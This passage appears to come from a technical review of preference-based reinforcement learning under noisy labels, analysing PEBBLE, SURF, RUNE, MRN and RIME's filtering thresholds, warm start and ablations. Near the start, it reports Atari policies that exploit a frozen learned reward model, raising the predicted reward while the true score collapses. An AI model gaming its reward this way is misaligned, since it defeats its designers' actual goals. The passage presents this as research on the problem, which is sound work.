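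Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) observed this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse than the originals. The predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the policies had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. When labelling continued during training, new labels could mark such behaviour as bad, but performance still sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

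### Results for each type of teacher

In 2021, Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and PrefPPO with all six B-Pref teachers on Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk, Button Press and Sweep Into. PrefPPO is the older method of Christiano and colleagues, rebuilt around a newer on-policy algorithm called PPO. To make the comparison fair, Lee's team gave both algorithms the exploration phase and disagreement sampling.

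They ran each combination ten times. On the locomotion tasks, they divided the average return by what the same type of algorithm achieved with the ground-truth reward, so a score of 1 means that learning from preferences worked as well as learning from the true reward. On the manipulation tasks, they used success rates. They reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out roughly the best and worst quarter of the runs and averages the rest. This keeps one extreme run from distorting the result, but it can also hide the effect of noise that ruins only one or two runs in ten.

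PEBBLE used labels more efficiently than PrefPPO and did better on most tasks, by a large margin in manipulation. Both learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but both often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, which sometimes give wrong labels.

The later experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2024) put numbers on this pattern for PEBBLE. The table shows averages over five runs, as returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the others:

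| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Mistake (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 |
| Quadruped-walk | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 |
| Button Press | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 93.1% |
| Hammer | 37.5% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 48.4% | 36.6% |

The effect of a 10% error rate depended on the task. This error rate reduced the return by 15% on Walker-walk and 53% on Quadruped-walk, but had little effect on Hammer, where PEBBLE did poorly even with perfect labels.

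The Skip and Equal teachers gave better results than the Oracle on Quadruped-walk in both sets of experiments, even though the Oracle never makes a mistake. The Oracle always names a winner, even when one clip is only slightly better, and the loss then pushes the two predicted sums apart as if the difference were large. The Equal teacher labels such pairs as ties, which pulls the sums together and is closer to the truth. Its labels therefore give some information about the size of differences that the Oracle's labels lack. The Skip teacher's advantage is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues describe it as skipping similar behaviours, but their algorithm skips pairs in which both segments are poor. Runs also varied a lot, and in Cheng and colleagues' results on this task, the Oracle's standard deviation was 194, larger than the amount by which it trailed either teacher.

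How the program chooses pairs affects how many near-ties the teacher sees. On Quadruped-walk, Lee and colleagues compared random selection with selection by the reward model's uncertainty, by coverage (picking clips that differ as much as possible) and by a combination of the two. The two rules based purely on uncertainty (disagreement and entropy) gave the best results. Coverage did not improve on random selection and took longer to compute.

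The uncertainty rules succeeded even though they led the Equal teacher to call more ties. Lee and colleagues think the rules succeeded because uncertain pairs give the reward model a lot of information. So the number of definite answers in a set of labels is a poor measure of how useful the labels are.

Selecting queries with predictions near one half makes a teacher's errors hard to detect, because the reward model assigns nearly the same probability to the right label and the wrong one.

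### An earlier study found less damage

Ibarz and colleagues (2018) tested mislabelling on nine Atari games three years before B-Pref. Their controllers first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on a reward learned from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. A program with access to the game score provided up to 6,800 labels per run. The researchers varied the program's rate of wrong labels and compared the resulting game scores, using the same set-up as their experiments with human labellers.

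They estimated that their human labellers made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. Simulated mistakes at that rate had little effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so in most pairs neither clip contains any and the label is a tie. Most of the information therefore comes from the few pairs that separate good play from bad, and errors on those pairs do more harm. Mistakes explain only part of the poor results with human labels in this game, because the labeller also penalised deaths, which the game score does not.

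The contrast with B-Pref has several possible explanations. The Atari controllers had demonstrations, which PEBBLE and PrefPPO did not. Their reward model also allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues, which limits how much any single wrong label can affect it. The games and learning algorithms were different too, and no experiment has tested these possible causes separately.

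Later papers often leave out this milder result. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), for instance, cites B-Pref and RIME for the claim that even 10% label error can significantly degrade performance, and adds that human labellers realistically disagree about 25% of the time. But if two labellers made independent random mistakes and otherwise agreed, a 25% disagreement rate would correspond to an error rate of only about 15% each.

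### Methods that need fewer labels

Much of the work after PEBBLE was aimed at getting the same performance from fewer labels. SURF (2022) adds pairs that the teacher never saw and labels them with the reward model's confident predictions. RUNE (Liang et al., 2021) gives the policy a bonus for visiting states where the reward ensemble's predictions differ. MRN (Liu et al., 2022) adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting Q-function fits the teacher's preferences.

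Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested all three against PEBBLE with the Mistake teacher at five error rates from 10% to 30%, with ten runs for each. These are the averages over all five rates:

| Method | Walker-walk | Cheetah-run | Quadruped-walk | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 692 | 605 | 209 | 50.1% | 19.1% | 26.2% |
| SURF | 211 | 341 | 126 | 42.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% |
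| RUNE | 584 | 424 | 153 | 27.0% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| MRN | 537 | 539 | 140 | 43.5% | 14.7% | 6.4% |

PEBBLE has the highest average of the four on all six tasks, and only RIME, which Cheng and colleagues ran alongside them, did better overall. SURF's return on Walker-walk is 69% below PEBBLE's, but the differences on Sweep Into are small compared with the spread between runs. The averages don't show that some of the newer methods matched or beat PEBBLE at low error rates and fell behind as the rate rose.

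The reversal is clearest with MRN. With the error-free Oracle, it succeeded in 67% of attempts on Hammer, compared with 37% for PEBBLE. With the Mistake teacher, it averaged 6%, compared with PEBBLE's 26%. How algorithms rank on perfect labels can therefore be a poor guide to how they rank on noisy ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of efficiency has made these methods rely too heavily on label quality.

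SURF may amplify the teacher's errors. If a few flipped labels lower the predicted reward for fast walking, the reward model will rank the slower walker higher in many pairs that the teacher never saw. When the model's confidence is high enough, SURF uses these predictions as training labels, which push the model further in the same direction. In Cheng and colleagues' settings, each batch contained four times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones, so a few wrong answers could produce many more.

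*SURF* warns that inaccurate predictions can significantly degrade learning, and the method uses a prediction only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, which Cheng and colleagues set at 0.99 or 0.999. This filters out uncertain predictions but lets confident mistakes through. High confidence is also easy to reach on long clips, where small differences per step add up. If 10% of the labels were flipped, a model that fitted them correctly would predict only about 0.9 for a typical clear pair, so predictions that pass the threshold may partly reflect overfitting to the noisy labels.

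The other two methods, RUNE and MRN, also give the existing labels more influence, though they do not turn predictions into labels. Contradictory labels can make the networks in RUNE's ensemble disagree, and its exploration bonus then rewards the robot for visiting states that are uncertain only because of the noise. MRN uses the same labels a second time to evaluate its Q-function, so a flipped label can mislead both steps. Cheng and colleagues did not test these explanations by switching off one component at a time, and part of the performance loss could come from settings the original developers chose for clean labels.

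Reusing unlabelled behaviour can be difficult for other reasons. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tried a different semi-supervised technique on their Atari reward models, but it barely reduced the number of labels they needed and made training less stable.

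## Keeping, dropping and flipping labels by their distance from the prediction

Once a reward model has learned that walking is better than falling, a label that marks the fall as better has a large loss. A program can therefore look for wrong labels without access to the true reward, by finding those the model fits worst. Small-loss selection treats the labels with the smallest loss as correct, trains on them and leaves out the rest. RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, uses a version of this rule and also reverses the labels that the model fits worst.

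The problem is that the model has learned from the same labels it is used to check. If it has already fitted the wrong labels, their loss is small too. Selection can only work if the model learns the correct pattern before the errors.

### Networks fit patterns before they fit errors

The main evidence for this order comes from image classification. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs after giving between 20% and 80% of the training images random labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while the networks still got many training labels wrong, then fell as they fitted the random ones. Networks probably learn correct labels first because images with the same correct label share patterns, so learning from one image helps with many others, whereas they have to memorise each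 random label separately.

The later decline in test accuracy can be large. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) trained an ordinary classifier on photographs with 30% label noise. Its test accuracy peaked at 88.3% during training and ended at 72.1%.

Small-loss selection is meant to remove wrong labels before the network memorises them. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) keeps almost every label at first, then drops a growing share over the first ten passes through the data, until that share equals the error rate. It trains two networks, each of which selects the training data for the other. On digits with half the labels corrupted at random, this raised test accuracy from 66% to 91%. *ChronoSelect* (2025) still describes the idea as a cornerstone of methods for learning from noisy labels.

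Gui and colleagues worked out when a small loss indicates a correct label. Applied to preferences, their argument starts from the best-fitting reward model, which gives the better segment of a clear pair a probability of 1 − ε. A correct label then has a loss of −ln(1 − ε), and a flipped one has a loss of −ln ε. For a small loss to indicate a correct label, the trained model's predicted probabilities must be within 0.5 − ε of the best-fitting model's.

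| Error rate | Loss of a correct label | Loss of a flipped label | Permitted error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

As the error rate rises, the two losses move closer together, and the model has to be more accurate to keep them apart. In experiments on photographs, Gui and colleagues found that training on more data widened the gap and made the selected labels cleaner.

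Selection can be expected to help less in preference learning than in image classification, for two reasons. First, image collections contain tens of thousands of labels, while a walking robot may have 500, collected in batches of 50 from behaviour that keeps changing. Second, a preference label has two possible answers, so a 50% error rate leaves no information. In a ten-class image problem with the same error rate, the correct class is still by far the most common if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine.

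### What RIME's theorem guarantees

RIME measures the distance between a label ỹ and the model's prediction P by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde y \,\|\, P) = \sum_i \tilde y(i)\,\ln\frac{\tilde y(i)}{P(i)}$$

When a label marks a winner, the divergence is −ln of the probability the model gives that winner, which equals the cross-entropy loss. The divergence is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 at a probability of 0.1.

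Cheng and colleagues assume that no correct label has a loss above some number ρ, and ask how small the divergence of a flipped label can be. The derivation is short:

1. The loss of a correct label is at most ρ, so the model gives the correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ).
2. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the model gives the wrong answer a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ).
3. A flipped label names the wrong answer, so its divergence is at least −ln of that number.

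$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde y_{\text{flipped}} \,\|\, P) \;\ge\; -\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right) \;\approx\; -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

The approximation comes from expanding the bound for small ρ. It is slightly too high, but the difference is negligible until ρ approaches 1.

| Largest loss of a correct label, ρ | Smallest divergence of a flipped label | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
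| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

With ρ = 0.1, every correct label has a divergence of at most 0.1 and every flipped one at least 2.35, so any threshold in between separates the two groups. With ρ = 0.5, the gap runs from 0.5 to 0.93. It closes at ρ = ln 2, and above that the groups can overlap. With ρ = 1, for example, a label with a divergence of 0.7 could be correct or flipped.

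The condition ρ < ln 2 is demanding. A loss below ln 2 means that the model gives the correct answer a probability above one half, so if this holds for every correctly labelled pair, the model already ranks all of those pairs correctly. A program could then find the flipped labels by picking out those that contradict the model's predictions. The theorem therefore guarantees a clean separation only when the reward model has already learned most of what it can from the labels. Before that point, its formula is a reasonable way to set a threshold, but only experiments can show whether the threshold works.

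The proof also covers pairs whose true label is a tie. The cross-entropy loss of a tie label is at least ln 2, even when the prediction is perfect, so for these pairs the minimum divergence the proof guarantees for a wrong answer is at most 0.69.

### The working threshold

In practice, RIME keeps a label if its divergence is below

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t \cdot s_{\text{KL}}$$

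The first two terms are the theorem's approximate bound, with ½ replaced by an adjustable α. Cheng and colleagues use α = 0.5, which also gave the best results when they tried values from 0.3 to 0.6 on Walker-walk.

The third term loosens the filter, because correct labels on new movements can have a large loss when the reward model has not yet learned to score what the policy now does. s_KL is the standard deviation of the divergences, which tends to rise when clips are unfamiliar. Its weight β_t falls steadily from 3 to 1, so the filter accepts more labels early on, when the model's predictions are less reliable.

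On the locomotion tasks, β_t falls by 1/30 with each pass over the labels and reaches its minimum after 60 passes. The manipulation tasks use many more labels and updates, so β_t falls ten times more slowly there. In a Walker-walk run with 1,000 labels, the reward model makes only about 150 to 200 passes. Cheng and colleagues found that RIME is sensitive to the weight of this term, and they recommend that the weight reach its minimum between a third and a half of the way through training.

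They also tried measuring uncertainty by how much the three reward networks disagree about each pair. This worked less well on Walker-walk, although it seems more precise because each pair gets its own threshold. The measure jumped whenever new labels arrived, and the filter then accepted too many of them. Disagreement sampling may explain this, since nearly every pair it selects would get extra tolerance.

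RIME uses a second, fixed threshold to decide which labels to reverse:

$$\tau_{\text{upper}} = 3\ln 10 \approx 6.91$$

A divergence above 6.91 means the model gives the label a probability below 0.001. RIME then treats the label as a mistake by the teacher and trains on the opposite label. It leaves labels between the two thresholds out of the current update but keeps them in storage, and they can pass a later check.

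A reward model reaches this level easily on long clips, because an average reward difference of 0.14 per step over 50 steps is enough. A threshold of 4 ln 10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0001, worked better on Walker-walk, but Cheng and colleagues chose 3 ln 10 as a compromise across the locomotion tasks.

A flipped label has little immediate effect because the model already gives the new label a probability above 0.999, so the gradient is less than a thousandth of its maximum size. Flipped labels probably help mainly by keeping the model's confident predictions from changing as it trains on other labels.

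### Four labels in one update

Suppose that a walking robot is 30 passes into training, so β_t = 2. The last update gave ρ = 0.5, and the divergences of all stored labels have a standard deviation of 0.6. The threshold is 0.69 + 0.25 + 1.20 = 2.14, so RIME keeps any label to which the model gives a probability of at least 12%. Four of the stored labels might look like this:

| Pair | Teacher's label | Probability the model gives the label | Divergence | What RIME does |
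|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and falling | Correct | 0.95 | 0.05 | Keeps it |
| Two similar walks | Correct | 0.30 | 1.20 | Keeps it |
| Fast and slow walking | Flipped | 0.02 | 3.91 | Drops it |
| Walking and lying still | Flipped | 0.0005 | 7.60 | Reverses it |

All four decisions are right, but the one about the similar walks depends on the uncertainty term. Without that term, the threshold would be 0.94, and RIME would drop a correct label that could have fixed an error in the model.

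The reward model now trains on the two kept labels and the reversed one. Suppose this raises the probability of the label on the similar walks from 0.30 to 0.55. That label's divergence is then 0.60, the largest of the three, so the new ρ is 0.60. The first two terms of the next threshold therefore fall from 0.94 to 0.81.

If the label on the similar walks had been flipped instead, every number in this calculation would be the same. RIME would have kept a wrong label, trained on it and used it to set the next threshold.

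### Estimating ρ from labels the filter has accepted

The theorem defines ρ as the largest loss among the correct labels, but nobody knows which labels are correct. RIME instead uses the largest divergence among the labels it has just trained on, including the flipped ones, so the estimate depends on the filter's earlier decisions.

The threshold can become too strict or too loose. If the filter has accepted a flipped label that the model cannot fit, that label may raise ρ from 0.5 to 1. The first two terms of the threshold then fall from 0.94 to 0.50, and the filter may discard correct labels. If the model instead memorises the flipped labels, ρ might fall to 0.1 even though the model has learned the wrong preferences. The same two terms then rise to 2.35, and the filter accepts more errors when the model's predictions are least reliable.

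RIME has no earlier estimate to use in the first round, so it starts with ρ = ∞. The working formula then gives an infinite threshold, because αρ grows faster than ln ρ, and every label passes. Under the theorem's exact bound, which approaches zero as ρ grows, RIME would reject every label. With α = 0.5, the first two terms of the working formula fall to a minimum of 0.31 at ρ = 2 and rise from there. A threshold that rises with ρ is convenient, since RIME should not reject many labels when its model fits badly, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, whose approximation holds only for small ρ.

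The first real value of ρ thus comes from a model trained on all the labels, right and wrong. A label with a divergence above 6.91 in this round meets both conditions given by Cheng and colleagues, so it would enter the training data in both its original and reversed forms.

The threshold settles later in training. With 30% of labels flipped, it converged to 0.972 on Walker-walk and 0.711 on Button Press, which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%. By that stage, the filter on Button Press drops nearly every label the model disagrees with. The formula may favour such values. If the uncertainty term were zero and the largest accepted divergence always equalled the threshold, a threshold of about 0.70, or a probability of 50%, would stay unchanged.

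The path to these values matters more than the values themselves. Cheng and colleagues compared the moving threshold with fixed ones at the same error rate, over five runs:

| Threshold | Walker-walk, return | Button Press, success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 98 | 36.8% |
| Fixed at 0.7 | 179 | 64.8% |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 256 | 58.0% |
| Fixed at 1.1 | 468 | 49.0% |
| Fixed at 1.3 | 325 | 56.6% |
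| Moving (RIME) | 741 | 80.0% |

A fixed threshold close to the final value did much worse than the moving one on both tasks. On Walker-walk, most of the fixed thresholds also did worse than PEBBLE, which has no filter and scored 431. A threshold of 0.5 accepts a label only if the model gives it a probability of at least 61%. At the start of training, this mostly selects labels that agree with the model's initial errors.

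### Where the reasoning is weak

A large loss can mean that the label is wrong, the pair is difficult or the model is wrong. The filter treats all three cases the same way.

Difficult pairs are common even in clean data. Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks for one pass over correctly labelled digits and found that the networks misclassified many of the same images each time. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that small-loss selection discards such examples, along with correctly labelled examples of rare types. In a robot task, a rare type might be the first few successful button presses among thousands of failures.

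Preference learning makes this worse because it deliberately selects difficult pairs for labelling, and the average prediction for these is often near one half. When that prediction is slightly on the wrong side, the wrong label has the lower divergence. For example, if the average prediction for the better segment is 0.45, a correct label has a divergence of 0.80 and a flipped one 0.60, so a threshold of 0.711 would drop the correct label and keep the flipped one.

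The argument also assumes that errors have no pattern. If a teacher consistently prefers robots that swing their arms, the reward model can learn this as easily as anything else, and the wrong labels will have small losses. *Mitigating Memorization in Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) describes the same problem in image classification, where the classifier quickly learns wrong labels that share a pattern, so they pass the filter.

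In Han and colleagues' experiments on digits, accuracy depended on the pattern of the wrong labels. MentorNet, an earlier selection method, reached 90.1% accuracy at a 50% error rate when they spread the wrong labels evenly over the other classes, but only 80.9% at a 45% error rate when they gave all the mislabeled examples of a digit the same wrong label. Gui and colleagues found that wrong labels could have a smaller loss than right ones once the wrong label was at least as common as the right one for some classes. In preference learning, Li and colleagues report that errors concentrated on particular kinds of pairs are often harder for RIME to filter than uniform noise.

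Poor early predictions are dangerous because the filter's mistakes feed back into the model. If the model wrongly favours standing still, the filter will reject labels that prefer walking, which could have corrected it. Han and colleagues note that a few bad selections can degrade a network that selects its own training data, so they have two networks select data for each other. *TREND* does the same with reward models, while RIME relies on a lenient threshold early in training and on pre-training the reward model.

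Reversing a label is riskier than dropping it, because dropping a correct label loses one piece of information, while reversing it creates an error that supports the model's mistake. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), many researchers turned to sample selection to avoid such false corrections.

All of these problems get worse as the error rate rises, because the losses of correct and flipped labels move closer together. Cheng and colleagues found that RIME failed at an error rate of 40% on Cheetah-run and 45% on Walker-walk, even with ten times as many labels. They judged the filter by the robot's final performance and did not report what share of the flipped labels it caught, so it is hard to tell which of these weaknesses matters most.

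Two later methods keep RIME's thresholds but treat the labels between them differently. Both start with cheap labels from models that relate images to text. *Preference VLM* (2025) sends a random selection of the labels in this middle band to human annotators, as far as the budget allows, and *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) sends them to an oracle. This is a sensible use of the filter, since another opinion is most useful on these labels. Neither method would send labels below the lower threshold for review, so this does not help with errors there.

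### Comparison with other methods for noisy labels

Cheng and colleagues also added four general methods for noisy labels to PEBBLE. The methods differ in how much a label can change the model when the model gives that label a probability near zero.

Label smoothing is the softening of labels already tried in B-Pref, which turns (1, 0) into (0.95, 0.05). Mean absolute error (MAE) replaces the cross-entropy loss −ln p with 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. The t-CE loss lies between the two. It uses the first t terms of the series for −ln p:

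$$L_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{(1-p)^i}{i}$$

With t = 1, this loss is MAE, and it approaches cross-entropy as t grows. Cheng and colleagues used t = 4, which limits the loss from a single label to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08.

Adaptive denoising training (ADT), which comes from research on recommender systems, is a simpler form of small-loss selection. It drops the labels with the largest losses, gradually raising the share dropped from zero to 30%.

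The table shows results with 30% of labels flipped. The "pull" column gives the size of the gradient with respect to the difference between the two segments' summed rewards, for a label to which the model assigns a probability of 1%.

| Method | Pull | Walker-walk | Quadruped-walk | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.99 | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| PEBBLE + label smoothing | 0.94 | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
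| PEBBLE + t-CE | 0.04 | 548 | 234 | 36.0% | 20.2% |
| PEBBLE + MAE | 0.01 | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| PEBBLE + ADT | 0 if dropped | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 0 if dropped | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Label smoothing made almost no difference, probably because it reduces the gradient from a suspicious label by only about 5% and softens correct and flipped labels alike. If 30% of the labels on a clear pair are flipped, the best-fitting prediction is 0.70 without smoothing and 0.68 with it. Lee and colleagues also found marginal gains from smoothing on Walker-walk at an error rate of 10%.

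The comparison omits the correction that Christiano and colleagues used, which changes the prediction instead of the label. This correction looks similar to label smoothing but reduces the pull in this example to 0.15, so the failure of smoothing is not evidence against it.

MAE and t-CE give almost no weight to labels to which the model assigns very low probability, so they act as a gradual form of selection. The gains were largest on Quadruped-walk and, for MAE, on Button Press. Both losses also give almost no weight to correct labels when the model is confidently wrong, which slows learning. Gui and colleagues note that MAE is hard to optimise for this reason.

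RIME and ADT, the two methods that drop labels, did best on all four tasks. RIME had the highest average on each, but its lead over ADT on Quadruped-walk and Button Press was far smaller than the spread between runs. On Quadruped-walk, RIME led by 6 points, while both methods had standard deviations above 180.

The comparison gives each method an advantage. ADT's maximum drop rate of 30% equalled the true error rate, which a user would not normally know and which RIME does not need. But Cheng and colleagues studied RIME's settings on Walker-walk at this same error rate, and most of the values they use performed best there.

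RIME also pre-trains its reward model, while ADT ran on ordinary PEBBLE. Without pre-training, RIME's two thresholds gave a return of 457 on Walker-walk and a success rate of 64.7% on Button Press, both below ADT's averages. These results support dropping labels with large losses, but they do not show that choosing those labels with RIME's threshold works better than dropping a fixed share.

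## Pre-training the reward model, and how much performance RIME recovers

RIME's filter compares each label with the reward model's prediction, so it should be least accurate at the start, when the model has learned from few labels or none. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the reward model before the teacher answers any questions, which they call a warm start. They also use the warm start to reduce a drop in performance that occurs in PEBBLE when exploration ends and learning from labels begins.

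### What PEBBLE loses when exploration ends

When exploration ends, Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE algorithm keeps its policy and replay buffer but resets the Q-function to new random weights. The reward model also has random weights because it hasn't been trained yet.

Discarding the old Q-function makes some sense, since it predicts future novelty and the policy is about to train on a different reward. But SAC relies on the Q-function to improve the policy, so a bad Q-function quickly damages a good policy. On Walker-walk with 30% of labels flipped, the changeover goes like this:

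1. The teacher labels the first 100 pairs, and about 30 of the labels are wrong.
2. The reward model trains on these labels, and PEBBLE uses it to recompute the reward of every stored transition.
3. The new Q-function, whose initial values are arbitrary, trains on the recomputed rewards.
4. The policy moves towards the actions that this Q-function rates highly and loses the varied movement it had learned.

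The damaged policy then produces the clips for the next round of questions. If the robot is twitching on the floor again, the teacher's answers carry little information, which is the problem exploration was supposed to solve.

Cheng and colleagues show the drop on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk with 30% of labels flipped. An exploring robot earns some true reward by accident, and in their plots this return falls sharply after the changeover and recovers slowly. The robot explored for 20,000 steps in this demonstration but only 9,000 in most of their main experiments, so the policy in the demonstration may have had more skill to lose. They relate the drop to earlier research in which a learner starts with a trained policy but not its Q-function, and soon forgets what the policy could do. A random Q-function can degrade the policy even when every label is right, and wrong labels make the problem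 worse.

### How the warm start works

RIME's reward model learns to predict novelty during exploration. Its output always lies between −1 and 1, whereas the novelty reward has no fixed limits, so the program first rescales it:

$$r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}}(s_t) = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r^{\text{int}}(s_t) - \bar r}{3\sigma_r},\; -1+\delta,\; 1-\delta\right)$$

Here r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the novelty rewards, and δ = 10⁻⁸ keeps the targets strictly inside the range. Suppose the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.8. A novelty reward of 0.7 becomes 1.2/2.4 = 0.5. A reward of 2.5 would become 1.25, which the program clips to just under 1.

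The policy and the Q-function train on the rescaled rewards. At each update, the reward model also trains on them, using the mean squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat r(s_t, a_t) - r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}}(s_t)\right)^2\right]$$

The program measures novelty against all the states visited so far, so the target for a posture falls as the robot repeats it.

When exploration ends, RIME keeps all three networks. The Q-function no longer needs a reset because it already fits the reward model's output, and training on the labels can then gradually change the reward from one for novelty to one for the task. This warm start requires no additional labels, and it takes little extra computation because PEBBLE already calculates the novelty rewards. In the demonstration on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, it made the drop in performance smaller and the recovery faster.

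### Why novelty might help to judge labels

A smoother transition does not explain why the filter should make better decisions. Cheng and colleagues argue that a warm-started reward model helps the filter early on because it contains more information than a random one. But that information is about how unusual a state is, not how well the agent walks or presses a button, which is what the labels are about.

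The warm-started model makes extreme predictions before it is trained on any labels. If the states in one clip are on average half a standard deviation more novel than those in the other, the predicted reward differs by about 0.17 per step, or 8.3 over 50 steps, and the model gives the more novel clip a probability above 0.999 of being preferred. A label favoring the other clip exceeds the threshold for reversal, so the first round of training uses both the original label and its reverse, which together give no information about which clip is better.

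The warm start can therefore help the filter only if the more novel states are reasonably often the better ones for the task. This is probably true of locomotion tasks, because an untrained robot spends much of its time lying down or making small movements. These states soon stop being novel, while standing up and moving fast remain rare. But an unusual fall is also novel, and in Button Press, reaching the button is only one of many unusual things an arm can do. Counting how many pairs the warm-started model ranks correctly before the first label arrives would test this directly, but Cheng and colleagues report only how well the robot performs.

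Research with other pre-training targets suggests that novelty may not be essential. Verma and Kambhampati (2023) found in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* that PEBBLE's results depended heavily on the reward model's initial weights. They used small grids in which an agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. Standard random weights made the predicted reward arbitrarily high in some cells and low in others, and the agent did much better when the high values happened to point towards the goal.

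Their remedy is to train the reward model to predict the same constant, such as 0.4, in every state the agent visited during exploration. On a 7×7 grid, averaged over three runs, this gave better results than four standard ways of setting the initial weights, and more consistent results than three of them. The fourth, setting every weight to zero, gave consistently poor results. A constant reward carries no information about novelty or the task, and it gives every pair of clips a predicted probability of one half. Some of RIME's gain may likewise come from removing the arbitrary differences in reward that a randomly initialized network predicts. The evidence is limited, however, because the simulated teacher made no mistakes and the largest grid had only 225 cells.

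Muslimani and Taylor (2024) ran a stronger set of experiments in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 50,000 steps of behaviour from a random policy and trained the reward model to give all of them the lowest possible reward. These labels are only slightly wrong, since random movement rarely earns a high reward. Muslimani and Taylor also put the same data in the replay buffer and trained the policy briefly before the teacher's first questions, so that the teacher would not have to judge the random behaviour again.

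Muslimani and Taylor added this pre-training to PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN on nine control-suite and Meta-World tasks. It significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and never made either significantly worse. Their simulated teacher made no errors either, so the results show that pre-training a reward model can reduce the number of labels needed, but not that it protects against wrong labels.

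Low rewards for random behaviour and high rewards for novel behaviour are overlapping targets. The states that an untrained robot visits most often are also the least novel, so both targets teach the reward model to rate them poorly. This low rating for common early behaviour could be the useful part of RIME's warm start. Comparing all three targets with the same flipped labels would show whether it is.

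### What each component contributes

Cheng and colleagues ran RIME with and without its three components, which are the warm start, the rule that drops labels and the rule that reverses them. The table gives averages over five runs, with 500 labels on Walker-walk and 10,000 on Button Press at a 10% error rate, and twice as many at 30%:

| Components | Walker-walk, 10% | Walker-walk, 30% | Button Press, 10% | Button Press, 30% |
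|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| Warm start | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
| Dropping and reversing | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| Warm start and reversing | 886 | 492 | 89.8% | 35.1% |
| Warm start and dropping | 842 | 693 | 96.9% | 51.4% |
| All three (RIME) | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

On Walker-walk at 10%, the two filtering rules without a warm start scored 688, below plain PEBBLE's 749. The standard deviations are 148 and 123, so the difference could easily be chance, and the safer reading is that filtering alone gave no benefit. Adding the warm start raised the score to 909.

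The warm start and the filter improve performance much more together than their separate effects would suggest. On Walker-walk with 30% label noise, the warm start alone added 52 points to PEBBLE's score and the filter alone added 26, but the full method added 310. The warm start therefore added 284 points when the filter was present. At 10% noise, it added 72 points without the filter and 221 with it. If the warm start only smoothed the changeover, it should help about as much without the filter as with it. The difference is the best evidence that the warm start improves the filter's decisions, although five runs per condition leave both estimates imprecise.

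The warm start also makes two changes, pre-training the reward model and keeping the Q-function when pre-training ends, and the ablation adds or removes them together. Keeping the Q-function could indirectly help the filter too, because a policy that still moves well produces clips that are easier to tell apart.

The warm start matters far less on Button Press than on Walker-walk. At 30% label noise, filtering alone raised the Button Press success rate from 22.0% to 64.7%. Adding the warm start raised it to 80.0%, but that further gain is within the spread between runs. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the number of labels. Walker-walk has only ten rounds of questions, so a bad start affects much of the training, while Button Press has 200.

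The contribution of reversing labels is surprising, since a reversed label has little immediate effect on the model. Without this rule, success on Button Press at 30% label noise was only 51.4%, though with standard deviations near 30 points, even this difference might be chance. Cheng and colleagues write that reversal always brought some improvement, but in one case, Button Press at 10% noise, adding it to the warm start slightly lowered success, from 92.7% to 89.8%.

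### Results across six tasks

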